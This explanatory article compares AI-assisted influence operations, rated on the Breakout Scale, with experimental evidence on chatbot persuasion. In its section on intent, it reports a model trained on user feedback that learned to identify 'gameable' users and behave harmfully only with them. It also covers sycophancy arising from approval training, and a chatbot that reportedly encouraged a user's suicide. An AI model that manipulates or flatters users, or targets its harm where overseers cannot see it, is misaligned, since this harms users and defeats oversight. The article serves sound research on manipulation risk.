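# Long private chatbot conversations and mass-posted AI propaganda as evidence about manipulation risk

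## Two channels of AI influence and how each is measured

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce fluent text on request. That text can influence what people believe and do through two channels. In the broadcast channel, someone posts or airs content to many people at once, who do not converse with its author. Examples include fake news sites that carry AI-written articles and networks of fake social media accounts. In the one-on-one channel, one person talks privately with a chatbot, whether for ten minutes or for months.

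Much of what is known about deliberate misuse concerns the broadcast channel and comes from investigations of influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Few of these operations seem to have found an audience. Anthropic reviewed nine that had used Claude and found that most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people. One might infer from the limited reach of AI-assisted operations that AI persuasion is a small risk.

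Felix Simon, a researcher on AI and news at Oxford, defends a version of this for elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he accepts that chatbots change opinions in experiments, but argues that political views are hard to shift and that a persuasive message still has to reach people whose attention is limited. The experiments also paid people to take part. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report similarly finds that belief change is measurable in experiments, while evidence of manipulation at scale is still limited.

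The objection to using mass-posted propaganda as evidence is that it tests the wrong channel. A post competes with everything else on the screen, whereas a person who opens a chatbot has already decided to pay attention to it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, makes an early version of this argument. It calls the impact of persuasion on social media "probably overblown", but still treats AI as a concern because the supply of personal interaction time had limited persuasion until then. Friends and partners probably shape a person's views more than advertisements do, and a chatbot company can more or less supply every voter with a friend, which no campaign can do.

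Outsiders who want to start private conversations also have trouble reaching people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a political chatbot, and in one round offered them a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chatbots that people already use have a much wider reach. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and use has grown a great deal since.

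### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

Influence need not be harmful, as when a doctor talks a patient into a vaccination. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

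Manipulation can do harm through its process or its outcome. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that the process is always harmful because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate, while the outcome is harmful only if the person changes a belief or an action to their own detriment. An article published under an invented journalist's name deceives readers about who wrote it even if none of them changes an opinion. Conversely, a chatbot that presents accurate evidence may shift opinions substantially without manipulating anyone.

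Attitude surveys cannot show whether a participant's attitude shifted because of good arguments, manipulative cues or both, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." The frequency of manipulative cues also did not consistently predict how much people's attitudes shifted. The size of an effect in an experiment therefore cannot by itself establish or rule out manipulation.

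People plan influence operations, but a chatbot can influence its users without anyone intending it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people when changing them improves its score, as when a recommender system gets more engagement from users it has made more predictable. Such an incentive is not enough for intent under the definition adopted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which requires that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Manipulation without such planning is incidental.

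A chatbot can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it when developers train it on user approval. People tend to approve of agreement, so this training leads to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The manipulation can also be selective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a small model trained on feedback from simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Only 2% of these users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded replies they should have rejected. The model learned to identify the gameable users from contextual cues and behave harmfully only with them. An investigator looking for covert operators would miss this behavior because no operator is directing it.

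Propagandists can also use private conversation, so the channel does not establish intent. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to give propagandists a new tactic, one-on-one chatbots.

### A formula for total influence

To compare the channels one needs a common quantity. A simple product will do:

**total influence = people reached × effect per person × share that persists**

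Reach is the number of real people who see a message or enter a conversation. The effect per person, or persuasive effect, is the average change in attitude compared with a control group, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Persistence is the share of that effect still measurable later.

In an invented example, a town is about to vote on a tram line. Opponents publish a post that 100,000 residents see, and it lowers their support by 0.1 points on average. A chatbot argues against the tram in conversations with 1,000 residents and lowers their support by 10 points on average. Multiplying the number of people reached by the average effect gives a total of 10,000 points for each. A month later, 10% of the post's effect and 40% of the chatbot's remain, so the totals are 1,000 for the post and 4,000 for the chatbot. If the chatbot had talked to only 100 residents, its total after a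 month would be 400, less than the post's.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used the first two factors in a study of vaccine content on Facebook, which MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises. They tested 130 headlines on survey participants in randomised experiments, used the results to predict the persuasive power of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who viewed the link. Misinformation flagged by fact-checkers did the most harm per view, but it received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine, much of it from mainstream outlets, lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total. This supports Simon's emphasis on reach, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, because a slight bias in one that hundreds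 of millions of people consult could have a larger total effect than a far more persuasive message that hardly anyone sees.

The third factor, persistence, matters because attitudes drift back. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a shift of about 13 points shrank to about 5 after five weeks, a persistence of roughly 0.4.

Because the product uses average effects, a conversation that moves 1,000 people by one point each scores the same as one that moves ten people by 100 points and the other 990 not at all. The difference may not matter much in a referendum, but it matters enormously to those ten people. The product also assumes that exposure ends and its effect then fades, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot every evening renews the effect before it can fade. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes this as a way around the problem of persistence, since the system only has to become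 the source a person trusts most and keeps coming back to.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of propaganda rarely have figures for its effect or persistence. They can observe its spread, which they usually measure with the six-step Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and refined it in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). An analyst counts the platforms that carry the content and the communities that see it. Platforms include newspapers and the statements of celebrities, and a community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source.

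| Category | How far the content has spread | An example from Nimmo's essay |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only one another |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without leaving its community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
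| Three | Several communities share it on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
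| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy | The storming of the US Congress on January 6, 2021, after sustained false claims of electoral fraud |

A low rating today is weak evidence that an operation will rate low next month, because ratings can rise quickly. Secondary Infektion stayed at Category Two for almost its entire run but reached Category Five once, weeks before a British general election.

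Nimmo uses the word "potential" in "potential impact" deliberately. An operation fails if nobody sees its content, but reaching people doesn't prove that it influenced them. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, the scale is attractive because analysts can use it without measuring any change in the targets' behaviour. They can rate operations from public posts while they are still running and decide which one to deal with first. AI companies use the scale in the same way. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rates one case Category One.

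The drawback is that a rating gives almost no information about whether posts changed what people think. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of devoted followers stays in Category One as long as nobody outside the group sees its posts. When Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted a Spamouflage video to 1.7 million followers, the retweet counted as a Category Five moment whether or not any of them believed the video. Category Six does cover consequences, but these are actions and policies rather than attitudes.

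A private conversation reaches one person on one platform, so it could hardly score above Category One on a scale that measures spread, however much it changed that person. Operations that cultivate relationships are also hard to rate by spread, though less so. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) involved an operator for hire whose hundred or so fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. No post went viral, and the operator was not trying to achieve that. Anthropic called for new measures as a result, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds by proposing a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI.

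### Why the evidence is lopsided

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence strictly, as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the intervention. Evidence on AI influence falls short of this standard in different ways, depending on its source.

Investigators judge propaganda by its typical reach. Their reports have the strength of including failures as well as successes, but they cover only detected operations. Reach may also be low because someone intervened. Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still building it, and it shut down several before they gathered an audience. The widest genuine reach in its nine cases came where state media, including radio and global television, carried the content.

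Experimenters measure an average effect against a control group, a comparison that investigators lack. Akbulut and colleagues had some participants discuss a topic with a chatbot and others read static information cards, then compared how much each group had changed. But researchers recruit the audience, so the message is certain to reach it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's measured effect would remain outside the survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Researchers also cannot ethically induce serious harm to find out whether a chatbot can cause it.

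Evidence about delusions and other grave harms consists largely of individual cases that became known because they were severe. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. Averages from ten-minute experiments do not bear on a case like this. The case also has no control group, and nobody can observe what the man would have done without the chatbot. Estimating risk from such cases would require knowing how many people have similar conversations and how they fare compared with similar people who have none.

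## Covert propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT and Claude

In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations that had used its models. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the company had exposed 30 by October 2026. The newer cases are more mixed.

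OpenAI published four sets of cases in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. Anthropic published nine cases in September. The table lists two of Anthropic's cases and all the operations that OpenAI rated in its four reports.

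| Source | Operation | Audience found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | "Trolling Stone": articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Facebook Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low Four |
| OpenAI, February | "No Bell": pro-Russian articles for African readers | One Facebook Page with about 3,000 followers, others with almost none; articles on African news sites | Low Four |
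| OpenAI, February | "Fish Food": posts for accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network | From 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch of posts | Top of Three |
| OpenAI, June | Two Chinese clusters posting about US data centres, technology and tariffs | Little or no engagement | One |
| OpenAI, August | A Russian-promoted "International Burke Institute" | Few views on most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
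| Anthropic, September | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Little observable engagement | Two |
| Anthropic, September | Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| OpenAI, October | "Bogus Bylines": Iranian articles under invented journalists' names | Almost 100 published articles; comments that people mostly ignored | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |
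| OpenAI, October | "Dark Clark": Russian fakes aimed at Latin America | Press coverage in Peru and Poland, and a response from a member of the European Parliament | Five |

Anthropic put one of its other seven cases in Category One, two in Category Two and three in Category Three. It did not rate the seventh, a group of Russian state-media staff.

Every operation in Category Four or Five got there through news outlets or radio, but not necessarily by reaching a large audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, yet it ranks above Fish Food because an article on a regional news site counts as a breakout into mainstream media and 150,000 views on X do not. The higher ratings in 2026 don't establish a trend, since there are few cases and the companies choose which ones to publish. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think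 tanks* that most campaigns OpenAI tracks still score One or Two.

### One prompt and six accounts

Fish Food gives unusually direct evidence about why some AI-written posts spread and others don't. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to the Rybar network used ChatGPT, mostly with Russian prompts, to write posts in several languages. Some appeared under Rybar's name, and others on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to it.

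One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote all six, so AI authorship cannot explain the difference in views. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely cause.

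Follower counts don't explain the whole difference in views. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet drew roughly 2,600 times as many views. The larger account's tweet got about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen for the smaller account's. OpenAI took the follower counts on 26 January 2026, so they may differ from those on the day of posting. Reposts, timing, X's recommendation algorithm or the wording of the tweets could explain the rest of the difference.

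This batch cannot separate these explanations, because each of the six tweets had a different text and came from a different account. To isolate the wording, someone would have to post several texts from the same account, or the same text from several accounts. The batch also has no tweets written by people, so it cannot show whether a propagandist's own words would have done better or worse from the same accounts.

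An older case allows a closer comparison because the videos all came from one account. OpenAI (2025) examined a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader and about 1,900 followers, part of an operation called Stop News. Its 56 videos ranged from 87 to 63,300 views, a difference of about 700 times, and the most popular had far more views than the channel had followers. A large following helps, but the individual video, or how TikTok recommended it, evidently mattered too.

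Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and investigates influence operations for OpenAI, has long considered distribution their main obstacle. In 2024 he told reporters that AI helps propagandists produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). A year later he had not seen operations get more engagement because they used AI. "Better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he said, according to GBH. Nimmo's employer sells one of those tools, but evidence from Anthropic, a competitor, supports the same conclusion.

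### Borrowed audiences

The French agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which the agency published under the names of invented journalists. Each of its roughly 70 sites had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the output. Anthropic found no sign that any of this spread beyond the network, but it stopped the operation early, so nobody knows whether the sites would eventually have attracted readers.

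In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that broadcasts on 98.9 FM. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator therefore already had an audience when they began using Claude. Local news outlets and Telegram channels also carried the material.

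The comparison supports Nimmo's view, although the two operations also differed in country, language, purpose and duration. It is weaker evidence about what Claude contributed, because the station had been on air for years and could have broadcast pro-Russian scripts written by people. Claude made the scripts quicker to produce, and the operator also used it to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The rating of Four describes the outlets that carried the propaganda. It doesn't measure how many people listened or how much of what they heard came from Claude.

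Propaganda operators without their own media outlet can try to get articles into other people's publications. The No Bell campaign did this under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists, and traced his photograph to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

The Iranian operation invented seven authors. Their articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). That follower count doesn't show how many people read a given article, and Johnson reports that the articles often attracted few comments or reactions.

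Wording probably matters more here than it did for Fish Food, because an editor has to accept the article first. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says he thinks ChatGPT helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. If he is right, the quality of AI text can sometimes help propaganda reach readers. It wouldn't make this difference everywhere, since one of the seven personas posted in a section of the website Daily Kos where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand.

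Dark Clark, the only operation that OpenAI has rated Category Five, succeeded mostly through older methods. Its operators reported that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of these events. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

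The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, but also for some of their fakes. OpenAI said that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI. A high rating for a campaign that used AI is therefore poor evidence that AI made the campaign successful.

### Weak reach and weak effect

Takedown reports rarely measure how much propaganda affects each person. To find out, researchers have to have people read the propaganda and then ask them what they think.

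In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with articles from real covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims as the originals, then asked Americans whether they agreed with each claim. About 25% of people who had read nothing on the subject agreed, compared with 43% of those who had read a GPT-3 article and 47% of those who had read the original propaganda. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by 18 percentage points, about four-fifths of the 22-point increase from the originals. These figures measure the share of people who agreed, so they are not comparable with an average shift on a scale from 0 to 100.

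Current models write far better than GPT-3, so that experiment no longer measures what models can do, but it still helps separate weak reach from weak persuasion. If everyone who saw a Fish Food tweet had reacted like a participant who read a whole GPT-3 article, the tweet with 57 views would have won over about 10 people, and the tweet with 150,000 views about 27,000. The first figure would then be low only because few people saw the tweet. Both figures are surely much too high, since many of those views came from people scrolling past a short post, while participants in the experiment read an article and answered questions straight afterwards.

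In a newer study, *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the switch, and in a survey experiment these articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The best-known study of exposure to propaganda in real social media feeds concerns human-written propaganda. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) tracked how often posts from Russian accounts appeared in Americans' Twitter feeds during the 2016 presidential campaign and surveyed the same people repeatedly. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

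This is evidence of a weak effect as well as narrow reach, at least for one campaign on one platform. It is consistent with the GPT-3 experiment because people in a survey read an unfamiliar claim with some care, whereas many of those who saw the Russian tweets already agreed with them and saw far more from politicians and ordinary news media. The study could also have missed small effects, or larger ones in a few people.

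Covert propaganda campaigns now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. An attitude survey could therefore find no effect from a campaign that had got millions of people discussing a fabricated scandal. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. An increase in searches doesn't show that anyone believed the stories, and some people may have been searching to check whether they were true.

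Renée DiResta, who helped run a project that tracked false claims about the 2020 US election, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. She adds that doubts remain about whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Nimmo's observations about engagement are compatible with this, since they explain why much of the extra content finds no audience but don't show how it affects the people it reaches.

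### Which operations the record misses

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people outside experiments and concludes that its success in studies has not carried over. If it had, we would expect to see the effects, since every political campaign can use AI. The takedown record fits Tadepalli's conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because it contains only operations that somebody detected. Goldstein similarly warned in 2024 against reading too much into OpenAI's cases, as GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reported.

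It is unclear whether the record of detected campaigns understates or overstates their typical reach. Operators skilled enough to avoid detection may also be better at finding an audience, which would make the record too low. But journalists and social media companies have more chances to notice an operation that reaches millions, and they may miss thousands that reach few people, which would make the record too high. AI companies partly avoid this second problem by detecting operations early, from their prompts.

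Nimmo said in 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted most of that quarter's operations at an early stage. Early detection keeps audiences small, so the operations' low engagement is weak evidence about what they would have achieved in a year. A ban also doesn't always end an operation. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, kept its website online and continued posting after the ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Of the 36 articles on the site that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's research.

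Operators can also use models that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot monitor. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from the same user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of this activity only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

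The Takaichi campaign is also a small test of the idea that hidden operations do better. OpenAI searched for its hashtags and found YouTube videos with at most four views and tweets that mostly drew no engagement. The most viewed post it found on the art site Pixiv was a meme with 108 views. The search was probably incomplete, since the user said the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Still, the operators evidently hadn't found an audience without ChatGPT.

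Some operators move from one company's models to another's. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was generating tweets in batches of 50. Companies can follow such moves by sharing information, but they have no comparable way to follow someone who switches to a model running on a private computer.

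Even the figures for detected operations can mislead. OpenAI at first put Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A Turkish company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia that let users choose how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. A large view count may therefore include few people, and some real people share posts only to mock them.

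Investigators outside the AI companies have to check such figures, because Anthropic cannot track an operation's content from its own systems once it is live. Tips from Meta and from All Eyes on Wagner led to two of the cases in the table. The United States now has less of this outside capacity. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) uses X's removal of a Chinese bot network to draw attention to what the country has dismantled, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. With fewer people looking, a year with few exposed operations could mean either that few took place or that others went undetected.

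The same company reports also describe romance scams and a clone of an activist's account used to message his real contacts. Nobody can assess these cases by counting views.

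## Political persuasion in ten-minute chatbot conversations

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes people's minds by paying participants to talk with one instructed to persuade them. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for several minutes, and then rate their agreement again.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published one of the largest such studies in *Science* in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran it with researchers from several universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in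 studies. The three samples total 76,977 participants, but some people may be counted more than once.

The conversations moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average. To measure how much the back-and-forth contributed, the researchers instead gave some participants a static message, which they could not reply to. Conversation moved attitudes 2.94 points (41%) more than the static message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5. The static messages therefore moved people by about 7 points, and the conversations by a little over 10.

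Conversation was therefore roughly 1.5 times as persuasive as a text that people could only read. That advantage is useful to a persuader, but reading alone still produced most of the effect, and a propagandist could make up the difference by getting 50% more people to read the text. This comparison assumes equal attention, though, and conversation may have a larger advantage outside a survey because it holds attention better.

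In other experiments, the advantage of conversation ranged from nothing to a factor of about two. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no evidence that interaction, or tailoring the message to the reader, worked better than a single generic message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a real form of broadcast persuasion, campaign video advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. After a conversation about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, the share of participants in favour was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group. The advertisement raised it by 13.5 points, so the conversation's effect was again 1.5 times as large.

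The chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The estimate for the advertisement is less certain because a technical fault replaced it with a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt a result from an earlier study.

That earlier study, which involved the same three researchers, found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than videos of people. The 2025 models evidently did better, but they also wrote about twice as many words per conversation. No model refused to argue for the position it was given. The newest political chatbot experiments ended in May 2026, so they did not test the strongest models now available.

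### Candidates, moral judgments and conspiracy theories

Views about candidates seem harder to move than views about policies. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. PsyPost reported that conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the shift came from Trump supporters who became more favourable to Kamala Harris. The researchers found that chatbots could also persuade voters during election campaigns in Canada and Poland.

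In a smaller experiment on legalising psychedelics, opinions shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points. According to Smithsonian Magazine, professionally made video advertisements typically move opinion on policy issues by about 4.5 points. Most people have probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which would explain why the chatbots changed their opinions more. The 4-point result is the better guide to a presidential election. However, the participants in that study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effect might not occur in real political settings.

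In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the moral judgments of 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. For four others, they spoke with a chatbot that talked about something else. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

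When the chatbot urged leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned 14 to 16 days later. When it urged strictness, as it did with only 26 of those who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 at the follow-up. On a 100-point scale, the immediate shifts would be about 6 and 16 points. Ratings of the other four acts did not change.

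The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway, so some of the shift might have happened without the chatbot. The comparison acts don't remove this problem by themselves, because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a sample of 53 leaves the size of the effect uncertain. They also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still find it unconvincing.

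The evidence on conspiracy theories is much stronger. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. In the second of two experiments, with 903 participants, average confidence fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked with the chatbot about an unrelated topic. Of those who first thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false.

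Some participants received a single message tailored to their theory instead of a dialogue, and their confidence in the theory fell by 11.8 points. After adjusting for the control group, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Dialogue was therefore about 1.3 times as effective as a message, close to the ratio in the *Science* study. Writing such a message still requires knowing what the reader believes.

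### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people of proven persuasive skill, a harder test than a short advertisement or a page of text. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments measured attitudes to UK policy issues, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

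| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching raised their average effect by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

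The AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, specifically how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

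Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is a much smaller decision than setting up a monthly donation. The canvassers also had to type, though their experience was in speaking to people, and all the persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI might not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows and trusts. Their results still show that a text chatbot can persuade people better than a mediocre human can.

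### Claim density

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it could write. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI models produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

Slowing the AI and shortening its messages had several effects, such as giving people more time to think of objections and making the AI seem more human. The researchers' main explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 such claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood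 them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Averages of large groups hide most individual differences, so nobody could predict the effect of a single conversation this well. The *Science* study found a weaker relationship, with claim density explaining 44% of the variation across conditions. In that study, telling the model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Adapting arguments to the participant's personal details added less than one point.

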